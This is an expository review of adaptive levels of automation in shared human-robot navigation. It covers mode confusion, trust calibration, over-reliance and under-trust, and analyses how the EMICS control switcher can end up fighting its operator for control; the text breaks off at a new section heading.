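# Adaptive levels of automation in shared human-robot navigation: mode confusion, over-reliance and under-trust

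## How a person and a robot's software take turns driving

A person and software can take turns driving the same mobile robot. In teleoperation, the person drives, usually from a distance with a joystick and a camera view. In autonomous navigation, the software plans a path to a goal the person has set and steers the robot there. A control switcher, which may be just a button, transfers control between them during the job. Researchers have built such robots mainly for dangerous work, such as searching collapsed buildings or dismantling nuclear plants.

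Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, staged a mock search on one floor of a computer science building in Birmingham. The operator sat in a separate location with a joypad, a mouse and a laptop that showed the robot's video feed and a map. The operator had to drive a small wheeled robot from area to area, looking for hazard signs and victims. Stuffed animals represented the victims, with a meerkat for a living victim and a teddy bear for a dead one. Each time the robot left a search area, the experimenter asked the operator to mark the victim's position and state, the type of hazard and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. Rescue teams ask robot operators for much the same sketch in real disasters.

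It is hard to draw and steer at the same time. Chiou and colleagues describe how their Expert-guided Mixed-Initiative Control Switcher (EMICS) should respond when an operator neglects the robot to draw and leaves it idle. EMICS detects the lack of progress and gives control to the navigation software, which starts driving the robot towards its goal again. The operator can take back control by pressing a button on the joypad.

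Designers of shared navigation systems can decide separately how much of the driving the software does, who can change that amount, and whether control switches entirely between the person and the software or is blended. Discussions of these systems often conflate the three decisions.

### How much the software does

A robot's level of autonomy, or level of automation, is the share of the driving that its software does. The Birmingham robot had only the two extremes, teleoperation and autonomous navigation. Grading the steps in between goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Sheridan explains in a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they proposed their levels to counter a common view at the time that a system was either automated or not.

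The scale has ten levels. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, applies a later version of it. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the robot suggests a course of action, which the person may accept or reject. At level 6 the robot carries out its own choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. Sheridan and Verplank never meant the scale to help designers choose a level, though critics faulted it for not doing so.

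A single number also can't show which parts of a task are automated. The agricultural review separates four stages at which automation can enter: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A robot can have high automation at one stage and low automation at another, for example if software picked out victims in the video while a person did all the steering.

Recent systems often use only a few named levels. *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, has three. At the most autonomous level, the robot carries out a mission while the operator watches and can pause or stop it. *MOSAIC* (2026), a framework for teams of robots, also has three levels. The operator can steer one robot directly, send it to a chosen position, or leave the whole team to work through a list of points of interest.

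### Who may change the level

Under human-initiative control, only the person can switch the level of autonomy. Under robot-initiative control, only the software can. Chiou and colleagues created this condition in a simulated arena by removing the operator's ability to switch. Under mixed-initiative control, either can switch the level, and each can override the other.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call automation adaptable if the person changes the level and adaptive if the system does. Human-initiative control is therefore adaptable, robot-initiative control is adaptive, and a mixed-initiative robot is both. An adaptive system needs a trigger, and De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give several examples from cars: an emergency in which the car brakes by itself, a particular place on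 the map, or a bodily signal that the driver is distracted.

Authors use "mixed initiative" more loosely than the other terms. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, traced the term to a 1970 computer tutoring program and found that robotics had no clear definition of it, so they wrote one. They define it as a collaboration strategy in which people and robots take the initiative from each other, or give it up, when the occasion arises during a mission. An initiative is any element of the mission, from the robot's motion to the choice of its goals, and it counts as mixed "only when each member is authorized to intervene and seize control of it". That condition excludes many systems called mixed-initiative, because they let the person interrupt the robot but never let the robot interrupt the person.

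Jiang and Arkin also grade how much initiative is mixed. They divide a mission into goal setting, planning and execution, and count the phases in which both the person and the robot hold initiative, from 0 to 3. If the person sets the goal and makes the plan, and the robot only carries it out, the count is 0, however independent the robot may look while it drives. Chiou and colleagues place their own robot at 2, counting navigation and the switching of levels as the elements that either side can take over. This fits the scale a bit loosely, since level switching is not one of the three phases. Goal setting is clearly not shared, because only the operator does it.

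Mutual authority can lead to conflict over control. *Tele-Traversability* (2026), a paper on teleoperating ground robots over difficult terrain, warns that the robot may override reasonable commands from its operator. In a mixed-initiative system, the operator can then override the robot, and the two may keep overriding each other.

In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) propose that planning include deciding who holds the initiative. Their planner models the operator's engagement as changing over time, partly in response to the planner's own choices. If the operator's attention is fading, the planner can compare the long-run results of waiting, asking for confirmation and carrying on alone. The paper is a short abstract that leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer paper.

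### Handing control over whole, or blending it

In the arrangements described so far, either the person or the software has had full control at any given time. De Winter and colleagues credit Sheridan and Verplank with distinguishing between *trading* control, where a person and a computer work on the same task at different times, and *sharing* it, where they work on the task at the same time.

Blended control is a form of sharing. The software continuously combines the person's command with its own and sends the robot the result. Chiou and colleagues describe it with a formalism from Dragan and Srinivasa, in which *U* is the operator's input, *P* is the robot's prediction of what the operator intends, and an arbitration function *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. In the simplest case the robot receives

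(1 − *a*)*U* + *aP*.

Suppose the operator uses the joystick to command a left turn of 10 degrees per second and the software commands 30. With *a* at 0.5, the robot turns at 20. With *a* at 0 this is plain teleoperation, and with *a* at 1 it is autonomous navigation, so the two levels of the Birmingham robot are roughly the two ends of this range. The value of *a* changes with the situation, and in most such systems the operator cannot set it. There is no moment of handover and the operator has nothing to press, but the robot may not do exactly what the operator commanded.

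This is usually called "shared control", a confusing term because many authors use it for any system in which the automation is imperfect and the person still matters. De Winter and colleagues object that many of those systems trade control instead. They also distinguish blending from haptic shared control, in which the software pushes on the steering wheel or joystick and the person can feel the push and resist it. One machine can use both trading and blending. Chiou and colleagues suggest adding blended control to their robot as a third level, which the switcher would select when the operator needs some help but not a replacement.

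### Why anyone builds a switcher

Neither the person nor the software is reliable enough to drive alone. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) argues that, for robots that drill and fasten on building sites, full autonomy is brittle when every task differs a little from the last, and pure teleoperation puts too much work on the operator.

Conditions on the Birmingham floor could make either driver perform badly. The person also had to fill in the floor plan, and in one office the WiFi was so weak that commands, video and map position all arrived late, so the video showed where the robot had been, not where it was. The software relied on a laser range finder, whose beams were deflected by shiny surfaces. The researchers had also put a box in one office that was missing from the software's map. The box narrowed the entrance, and the robot would slow to a crawl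 or get stuck while it tried to plan a way through.

Conditions in real disasters are worse. Chiou and colleagues write that after the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, plant workers with brief training drove robots for hours in hazmat suits. They add that operators at the World Trade Center in 2001 were short of sleep, and that dust and poor light further reduced their already limited view.

Switching can help because the operator and the software tend to fail at different times. Software can keep the robot moving while the operator draws, and an operator who sees the laser readings getting noisier can take over before the software gets lost. The operator may also know something that the software's estimate leaves out. Shekhar and colleagues give the example of a snow-covered bridge, which a human has to drive across even if the robot's efficiency estimate favours another choice.

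*Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* describes choosing a level as a trade-off between convenience and safety, with manual control safer but slower. That seems too simple for robots like these. It assumes an attentive operator with a good view, and manual control is not obviously the safe option when the operator has a pen in one hand and is watching delayed video.

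None of this shows that the software should be able to switch control, because a button would be enough if the operator always noticed the need and had a hand free. The argument for letting the software switch is that the operator may be too absorbed to act, may have collapsed, or may have lost contact with the robot. Chiou and colleagues give loss of contact and incapacity as reasons for their design but did not test them. The argument also assumes, as they state, that the operator is willing to give up and receive control, and that whoever receives it can correct the problem.

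### Trust, reliance and calibration

Willingness to hand over control involves trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, either another person or a piece of automation, will help achieve a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is relevant only when the person depends on the agent for something.

Reliance is the act of engaging the software or leaving it in control. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so either can occur without the other. An operator may trust the navigation software completely and still drive by hand because setting a goal on the map takes more effort than steering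 two metres to the left. Another may distrust the software but leave it driving because they have no hand free. Who was driving, and for how long, is therefore weak evidence of how much the operator trusted the software.

Researchers don't all define trust the same way. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, a study of a talking social robot, Heron and Lau (2026) treat trust as a willingness to rely on the agent, which is an intention in Lee and See's scheme. Two studies of "trust" can therefore measure different stages of that scheme.

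A person's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust *overtrust* when it exceeds the system's capabilities and *distrust* when it falls short of them. They also describe *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability changes. With poor resolution, a large change in how well the software drives produces only a small change in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator with high specificity would trust the Birmingham robot's software along a clear corridor, trust it less near the shiny surfaces, and trust it again afterwards. An operator whose trust was right on average but the same everywhere would still leave the software driving in some places where it was about to fail.

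The standard terms for the behaviour that follows from bad calibration come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which can include failing to monitor it. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation, which they say is often caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

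Fukushima may be another case of disuse, like the paper mills. Some of the robots there had autonomous capabilities, and Chiou and colleagues attribute the decision to use pure teleoperation to a lack of trust. But whether that was disuse depends on how well the software would have driven inside a wrecked reactor building, which nobody learned because the operators did all the driving. Any judgment of misuse or disuse has the same difficulty, since it compares what happened with what would have happened under the other driver.

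When a person and a robot's software switch control during a task, the person can go wrong in three ways. In mode confusion, the person is wrong or unsure about which mode is active or what it will do. In over-reliance, the person leaves the software in control when taking over would give a better result. In under-trust, the person trusts the software less than its performance warrants, and so refuses or cancels useful help.

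## Why people lose track of who is driving, and rely on the robot too much or too little

Most of the theory about mode confusion, over-reliance and under-trust comes from aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where people supervised automation long before they shared control of mobile robots. It explains each error as a series of steps that seem reasonable to the person taking them. Researchers have observed some of these steps and inferred others, and only a few of the observations involve a robot.

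### How a mode change catches the operator out

A mode error happens when someone does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, the error requires both a person who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds to the same input differently in different modes, so it can't happen on a machine with only one mode.

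Suppose a robot has a single button that toggles between teleoperation and autonomous navigation, and the software can also switch modes. The robot has stopped in a doorway under software control. The operator looks up from drawing a floor plan, correctly judges that the robot needs manual control, and presses the button to take over. But the software had already switched to teleoperation a second earlier, and the operator didn't notice. The press therefore returns control to the software, and the operator pushes a joystick that no longer steers the robot.

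This chain rarely starts under human-initiative control, because only the operator can change the mode. The operator can still forget the mode later, but knew it when setting it. Early work on mode errors dealt with devices whose mode only the user could change, such as word processors. Once software can change the mode by itself, the operator has to notice changes made by the software. Missing one can also lead the operator to do nothing, because someone who believes the software is driving will carry on drawing while the robot sits idle.

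Pilots can lose track of which mode an automated flight system is in, because the system can change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. In simulator tests, most airline pilots did not realise during an aborted takeoff that the automatic throttles were still controlling the thrust. A few of them could describe the active modes correctly afterwards, so they knew the rules but had not applied them in time.

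### What an alarm leaves out

The obvious remedy is to announce every change in the level of automation. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021), twenty people drove a simulated robot. At each change, they heard the alarm that signals autopilot disconnection in aircraft, heard a synthetic voice name the new level, and saw a notice on the screen.

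None of the three signals gave the reason for a switch. When the voice announces teleoperation, the laser readings may have become too noisy, in which case the operator should drive until they clear. A box may be blocking the doorway, in which case the operator needs another route. Or the robot may only have been slow, and the operator should hand control straight back. The announcement is the same in all three cases, and it doesn't indicate whether the robot will switch again in ten seconds. The researchers explained the switching algorithm to participants during training, but acknowledge that they made no explicit effort to make the system more transparent while it ran.

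An alarm with a single threshold also comes late, because it gives no signal while a problem grows and then indicates only that some value has passed the threshold. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that automation causes trouble when it silently compensates for a growing fault, as when an autopilot kept a plane level by turning the control wheel while fuel leaked from one wing. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed the plane to a human first officer instead. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have learned of the trend before anything failed.

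Navigation software compensates in much the same way when it slows down and replans around bad laser readings. The equivalent of the first officer's remark might be a message that the robot has replanned four times in the last minute. But Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to design such messages well, and that existing attempts tended to irritate people as much as they informed them.

Norman's comparison of autopilot and first officer was a thought experiment, and he was still planning a formal test when he wrote the paper. He had better support for the claim that people overlook information in plain view. In an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA Ames, the second officer failed to notice the turned control wheel, despite having read the accident report. A human partner does not guarantee good feedback either. In a United Airlines simulator study that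 Norman cites, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

There is less direct evidence for mobile robots. Chiou and colleagues asked operators how much they agreed that they had accurately perceived the robot's intentions, and that it had perceived theirs. Among the ten people under mixed-initiative control, the average rating for this "shared understanding" rose from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5 over five trials. Those with higher ratings switched levels less often and finished sooner. But someone making a mode error would also report understanding the robot, at least until the error had consequences, and finishing quickly may make people feel that they understood. To detect mode confusion, an experimenter would have to ask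 operators which mode they were in and compare their answers with the actual mode.

### How good performance leads to over-reliance

People start to over-rely on automation when it works well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described industrial operators whose remaining job was to monitor an automatic controller and take over if it failed. While the controller performs acceptably, the operator sees no problems and stops monitoring it effectively. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a source of information where very little happened. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

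A developing fault is hard to see because the controller corrects for it until it no longer can. The operator then takes over with little knowledge of the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The operator may also be out of practice, yet needs more skill than usual because something has gone wrong.

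Norman later made a similar point about self-driving cars that need a human supervisor. He wrote that "automation was most dangerous when it was mostly there", because supervisors come to expect it to work.

Bainbridge's worry about practice matters less for a robot that changes drivers every few minutes than for a plant that mostly runs itself, because an operator who regularly drives by hand is unlikely to lose the skill. Operators lose track of the robot's surroundings more easily. An operator who looks up to find the robot stuck may not know which way it is facing, what is behind it or how it got there, and a forward-facing camera won't help much.

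The best evidence that reliable automation weakens monitoring comes from people who were doing other tasks at the same time. Lee and See review a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which operators monitored highly reliable automation alongside other tasks and became worse at detecting its failures. In an earlier study, where monitoring was the only task, operators caught almost all failures. The 1993 result held when researchers repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults, which addressed concerns that the participants had been inexperienced or the failures unrealistically frequent. In another experiment, participants who did the automated task by hand for 10 minutes were substantially better at detecting failures afterwards.

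People with nothing else to do monitor well, which is hard to reconcile with Bainbridge's claim that such monitoring is humanly impossible. But the experiments with several tasks are the relevant ones for someone who also has to draw a floor plan.

It is less clear whether trust makes people look away. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and eye movements. People who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less (average correlation −0.31), but trust accounted for only about 10% of the variation in looking. The average comes from three correlations in two experiments, one with 35 participants and one with six.

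A missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Lee and See report Neville Moray's argument that infrequent monitoring can be the best policy, because monitoring takes attention and failures are rare. An operator who checked at the right intervals would still miss some failures.

### How under-trust keeps itself going

An operator who is deciding whether to hand over control has two drivers to compare. Lee and Moray built a model of this comparison in the early 1990s, using experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant. Call a person's trust in the automation *T* and their confidence in doing the job by hand *C*. People tend to use the automation when

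*T* − *C* > 0

and to work by hand when the difference is negative. Two operators who trust the software equally may therefore behave in opposite ways, because one of them is more confident at the joystick. Lee and See give an example from car navigation: errors by a navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

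Lee and Moray found that trust and reliance have inertia, so people don't switch the instant the difference changes sign. A fault affects trust most when it occurs, its later effects fade exponentially, and trust takes time to recover. Their time-series equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' overall patterns of reliance.

In the model, an operator who starts out distrustful can stay that way. People can judge software that marks possible targets in a video without relying on it, because they can check the marks against the picture. But they can judge software that acts, such as a pump controller or a robot's navigation system, only while it is in control. If the operator takes over and keeps driving, they get no new evidence of how well the robot navigates, so *T* stays low and they have no reason to hand control back.

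Lee and See suggest that this is one reason why trust did not recover fully in Lee and Moray's work after the automation became more reliable. The same feedback may lead people to use automation all the time or not at all. Two operators with almost the same initial trust can end up trusting the software very differently if that small difference decides whether they try it. Displaying the path the software would have taken might weaken this feedback a little, although seeing a plan is weaker evidence than seeing the robot get through the doorway.

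In the studies that Lee and See review, people's trust tends to reflect the automation's worst behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable results can reduce trust more than a large constant fault, because people can learn to allow for the constant one.

Attachment to a skill can also keep people from handing over control. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In her account, workers who only watch lose practice and status. Such workers may prefer to do the job by hand, however good the controller is.

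### The same habit in four situations

The better driver can change from one moment to the next, as in this example with invented numbers. A robot has to get through a series of narrow passages. Its software clears a passage 95% of the time when sensor readings are clean and 60% when they are noisy. The operator clears a passage 85% of the time when free to concentrate and 60% when busy with another task.

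| Situation | Software succeeds | Person succeeds | Better driver | Cost of the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensors, person free | 95% | 85% | Software | 10 points |
| Clean sensors, person busy | 95% | 60% | Software | 35 points |
| Noisy sensors, person free | 60% | 85% | Person | 25 points |
| Noisy sensors, person busy | 60% | 60% | Either | None |

An operator who always leaves the software in control, perhaps with the same level of trust throughout, is over-relying on it only in some conditions. When the sensors are clean, leaving the software in control is the right choice whether or not the operator is busy. When the sensors are noisy, it does no harm if the operator is busy, but if the operator is free, it is over-reliance and loses 25 passages in every hundred.

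An operator who always drives by hand does well when the sensors are noisy but loses 10 points when they are clean. If the operator is also busy, the loss from this under-trust grows to 35 points, more than from any other mistake in the table.

The benefit of switching well depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose noise affects one passage in ten and the operator is busy half the time, whether or not there is noise. Leaving the software in control throughout clears 91.5% of the passages, and choosing the better driver every time clears 92.75%. An operator who would have to neglect other work to gain little more than one extra passage in a hundred might reasonably leave the software in control. Moray had this kind of case in mind. If noise affects half the passages, the gain rises from 1.25 percentage points to 6.25. Even the smaller gain could be worthwhile if a failed passage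 means losing the robot.

The operator's 85% also applies only if they know where the robot is. If they look up after several minutes of inattention and would manage only 55%, leaving the software in control is better, even in the noise. The mistake in that case was the earlier failure to watch, which made taking over a bad option.

Lee and Moray's comparison identifies the best driver in every row if *T* and *C* match the true percentages. Suppose instead that a bad experience in the noise has lowered the operator's trust to 70% everywhere. In the second row, a busy operator who realises that their own success rate has dropped to 60% will still correctly hand over to the robot. One who believes it is still 85% will take over, and the success rate will fall by 35 percentage points. The apparent under-trust is then partly overconfidence, which Patton notes is common, especially in difficult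 tasks.

### How well trust predicts who drives

People who report more trust in automation use it only slightly more on average, which suggests that trust does not largely determine reliance. Patton's review of published experiments found a mean correlation of 0.15 between the two (her discussion of the same review gives 0.13), so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, and Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment produced three slightly negative ones.

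These weak correlations don't refute Lee and Moray's model, because they come from comparing different people, whereas the model describes how one person's choices change over time. The model also predicts that trust alone will be a poor guide to those choices, because they depend on self-confidence too.

Patton tested the combination of trust and self-confidence in three experiments. In a warehouse-management task, people used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. The same relationship appeared in a second experiment, where participants had to detect hostile ships, but she measured both attitudes only at the end, so using the automation could have produced them. In the third experiment, also with ships, both perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced use. These results directly support the model's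 comparison of trust with self-confidence, though they don't come from people driving robots.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, attempted the harder job of predicting when a particular person will switch. Sixteen people drove a simulated car whose automation never made an error, although nobody told them so. Once the automation became available, they could turn it on or off as they liked. The model updates each driver's trust once a second:

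*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*.

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, *a* sets how much of the present trust carries over to the next second, *b* is the effect of the construction zone, and *c* is a steady drift. Perceived risk and mental workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below the driver's risk threshold.

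The model was right more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. But for the two drivers with a perfect score, none of the predicted values crossed a threshold, so the model had only predicted that nothing would change. The researchers then took the seven drivers whom the model described best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and tested it on the second. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four of them but fell to 41% and 36% for two others. Parasuraman and Riley had warned in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that large individual differences make the use of automation hard to predict.

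Among the drivers whose attitudes the model tracked well, estimated trust tended to fall in construction zones, although the car handled those as reliably as the rest of the route. This hints at miscalibrated trust. People may judge automation partly by how difficult the road looks.

The trap of under-trust has the least support in robot studies. Chiou and colleagues found that trust rose significantly over five trials under mixed-initiative control but not under human-initiative control. This fits the idea that people learn to trust a robot by being made to watch it drive. But the increases were similar, from 4.6 to 4.9 in one group and from 4.35 to 4.55 in the other, and each group had ten people.

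The researchers also found that, under human-initiative control, people who believed more strongly that their own actions determine what happens to them trusted the robot less. They suggest that such people are reluctant to hand over control and so never learn how reliable the robot is. But the software drove for about 80% of the time in that group, so most of its members had plenty of chance to watch it. A proper test would recruit operators who refuse to hand over control, make some of them watch the software drive, and then see whether those operators trusted it more and chose to use it.

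## How a switching algorithm decides, and why it can fight the operator

Switching software needs evidence that the current driver, whether person or robot, is doing badly before it transfers control to the other. EMICS, the baseline switcher in several experiments, gets this evidence from the robot's speed. A stationary robot is often in trouble, but sometimes the operator has stopped it on purpose, and speed alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

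### Measuring lost progress

To measure progress whether the person or the robot was driving, Chiou and colleagues ran a navigation planner continuously in the background. The planner finds the shortest route on the map and calculates how fast the robot should be moving along it. This route accounts for walls, whereas simply comparing the robot's direction of travel with the direction of its goal would make a robot correctly driving round a corner seem to be going the wrong way. The planner leaves out sensor noise and any obstacle missing from the map, so it sets an optimistic standard.

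EMICS subtracts the robot's actual forward speed, *s*_R, from the planner's speed, *s*_E, to get an error:

*e*_t = *s*_E − *s*_R.

The robot's top speed is 0.4 m/s, but the error never exceeds 0.1 m/s because the robot can't change its speed by more than that in one step. The error therefore reaches its maximum when the robot is stationary but should be moving. By the same reasoning, it also does so when a cautious operator drives steadily at 0.2 m/s where the planner would speed up.

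One bad reading shouldn't trigger a switch, so EMICS smooths the error with an exponential moving average:

*E*_t = *αe*_t + (1 − *α*)*E*_(t−1).

In his doctoral thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-based Control*, Chiou (2017) explains that this average filters out brief spikes and follows a trend faster than a simple moving average. The factor *α* sets how much the newest reading counts. The researchers chose 0.06, at which a reading loses half its weight after about 11 samples. If *α* were 0.5, two samples at a standstill would bring *E* to 0.075 m/s, so a brief hesitation would look much like a breakdown.

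### Fitting the threshold to people's own switches

The researchers took both *α* and the threshold for switching from human behaviour. In an earlier experiment, 23 people had driven a simulated robot under human-initiative control. The researchers replayed these recorded drives through a simple switcher that proposed a change whenever *E* passed a threshold. They tried many pairs of values and scored each pair by how closely the proposed switches matched the real ones:

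*j* = Σ|*t̂*_k − *t*_k| + *cp*.

The first term sums the gaps between the time of each proposed switch, *t̂*, and the time of the operator's switch, *t*. In the second term, *c* is the number of false alarms, which were proposals more than five seconds from any real switch, and *p* is the penalty for each. The best pair was *α* = 0.06 and a threshold of 0.07 m/s, which is 70% of the maximum error.

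When people used this threshold switcher in a small pilot experiment, it switched so often that the researchers judged it intrusive and impractical. They describe it as oversensitive to drops in performance but don't explain why the fitting made it so sensitive.

The fitting method may be part of the problem, because it rewards a switching algorithm for copying the times at which people switched, whether or not switching helped. Chiou found that people switched for reasons other than poor progress, such as preferring one level or expecting trouble ahead. One of the 23 operators switched 37 times, compared with an average of about ten, going back and forth at almost every corner even where it didn't improve performance. A threshold that partly reproduces such habits will trigger switches too readily.

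Replaying old drives also can't show how people react to a switcher. A proposed switch had no effect in the recordings, where the operator carried on driving, so the fitting procedure had no conflicts over control to penalise. In the pilot, each switch took control of the robot from someone who might want it back.

### Three rules and an exception for reversing

The researchers replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. An error of 0.07 m/s, for instance, counts as "medium" to a degree of about 0.67 and as "large" to a degree of 0.25. EMICS then applies three rules:

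1. If the error is small or medium, leave the level of autonomy alone.
2. If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, change the level.
3. If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave the level alone.

The algorithm applies the rule with the strongest support. At 0.07 m/s that is the first rule, so it doesn't switch. The decision changes at about 0.074 m/s, where the error becomes more "large" than "medium". Chiou and colleagues expected fuzzy logic to make switching smoother and less intrusive, but the output is still either a switch or no switch. For a robot that isn't reversing, the new rules amount to a threshold about 5% higher than the old one.

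The exception for reversing is a bigger change. When the operator is backing a robot out of a corner where it is stuck, the error is at its maximum. The plain threshold would hand control to the software mid-manoeuvre and might cause a collision. Under the third rule, EMICS waits. The researchers didn't test the exception separately from the rest of the redesign, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from it.

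The rules are the same whoever is driving. EMICS measures how badly the current driver is doing and switches control to the other driver if performance is bad enough. It does not estimate how well the other driver would do.

### Stopping to read a hazard sign

In the Birmingham search, each navigation goal was the centre of an office, and operators could see the victim and the hazard sign from there. Some operators drove closer to a sign anyway, to make out the letters or get better light on it. Suppose one of them stops beside the sign while the goal is still the centre of the room. The planner's speed is above zero, the robot's speed is zero, and the error stays at 0.1 m/s. If *E* starts at zero, then after *n* samples

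*E*_n = 0.1(1 − 0.94^*n*).

*E* is 0.046 m/s after 10 samples and 0.069 m/s after 19. At the 20th sample it reaches 0.071 m/s and passes the original threshold. The fuzzy version switches two samples later. The paper gives no sampling rate, so the delay in seconds is unknown. At ten samples a second, the operator would have had about two seconds to read the sign.

Now suppose the operator has stopped to draw on the floor plan and forgotten about the robot. The planner's speed, the robot's speed and every value of *E* are the same as before. The joystick input is also the same, because both operators have let go. Software control would help the operator who is drawing, but it would drive the robot away from the sign the other is trying to read.

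EMICS's responses in five situations from the Birmingham trials show where the speed error is a good guide and where it isn't.

| Situation | Current driver | EMICS's response | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stands idle while the operator draws | Person | Gives control to the software | Yes |
| Robot stands still while the operator reads a sign | Person | Gives control to the software | No |
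| Operator backs the robot out of a corner | Person | Waits | Yes |
| Robot is stuck at a box missing from the map | Software | Gives control to the person | Yes, if the person is free |
| Operator edges slowly past the same box | Person | Gives control to the software | Probably not |

The situations in the two rows about the box can occur one after the other. The planner has no record of the box, so its speed stays high. When the software gets stuck, EMICS gives control to the operator, who creeps through the narrow gap. Creeping also produces a large error, so EMICS returns control to the software that just failed to get through.

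### Round and round

When the software takes over beside the hazard sign, it starts driving towards the centre of the office. The operator hasn't finished reading and presses the button to take the robot back. The robot is then stationary again, or moving away from its official goal, so the error builds up as before. EMICS switches again, and the operator switches back. This conflict for control arises because the operator wants to read the sign, while EMICS is comparing the robot's speed with a route to a place where the operator no longer wants to go.

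Chiou and colleagues designed EMICS to reset the smoothed error after every switch and wait at least a couple of seconds before switching again. The conflict happened despite this pause, and they take that as a sign that it unfolds over a longer period, such as several seconds.

Some invented timings show why. Suppose EMICS takes ten samples a second and pauses for two seconds, and the operator needs one second to take back control. The first takeover comes 2.2 seconds after the robot stops. Each later one comes 4.2 seconds after the operator regains control, which is the pause plus another 22 samples. An operator who wants to look at the sign for 15 seconds loses control three times. A 20-second pause would reduce this to one interruption, but if the operator had just switched to manual control and then looked away, it would also leave the robot idle for much longer.

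Engineers often use pauses like this to stop a system from switching rapidly back and forth between modes. *SWIFT-Nav* (2025), a navigation system for drones, combines a minimum time in each mode with separate thresholds for entering and leaving it, and requires the conditions for a switch to hold for a set number of steps. These measures work well when a reading fluctuates around a threshold. But the error beside the hazard sign rises to the maximum and stays there until the operator moves on, so it would pass any persistence test that the error from a neglected robot would pass.

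Another of the drone's safeguards is closer to what EMICS lacks. The drone must have a clear line of sight to its goal before it leaves hazard-avoidance mode, because otherwise it would soon have to switch back. The equivalent for EMICS would be to check whether the operator's reason for taking control still applied. That is harder, because EMICS can't observe the reason directly.

### The two assumptions that fail

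EMICS assumes that the operator will accept a switch and that the new driver can correct the problem. The hazard sign and the box break these assumptions.

Beside the sign, the operator is unwilling to hand over control, and there is no problem for the software to correct. Driving to the centre of the room reduces the error but makes the sign harder to read. At the box, the operator might be glad of some help, but the software has already proved unable to provide it.

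Chiou and colleagues trace both failures to a mismatch between the operator's idea of good performance and the one built into EMICS. The system relies on the driver following the planner's route fairly closely towards the goal on the map. An operator who decides to explore has changed the goal without entering the change in the system. Clicking a new goal beside the sign should in principle prevent the conflict, because the planner's speed would fall to zero when the robot got there. But operators are unlikely to stop and do this every time they want a closer look at something.

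This account also explains why the conflict appeared with the real robot and not in an earlier simulated trial. The simulated task was to drive through an arena and back, which gave operators little reason to leave the planned route. In the building, they had signs to read and a gap to squeeze through. The evidence is the researchers' observations and operators' reports that EMICS sometimes felt intrusive and kept them from driving freely. The trials didn't vary the operator's purpose while keeping everything else the same, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

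Some operators may also be unwilling to give up control because they like to drive. *SAPS* (2026), a paper on combining human steering with a pretrained robot controller, cites a study of 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, in which some participants preferred to keep control even when that made them perform the task worse. A switch that is correct by every measure of progress could still start a conflict with such an operator.

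### When a blended controller has the wrong goal

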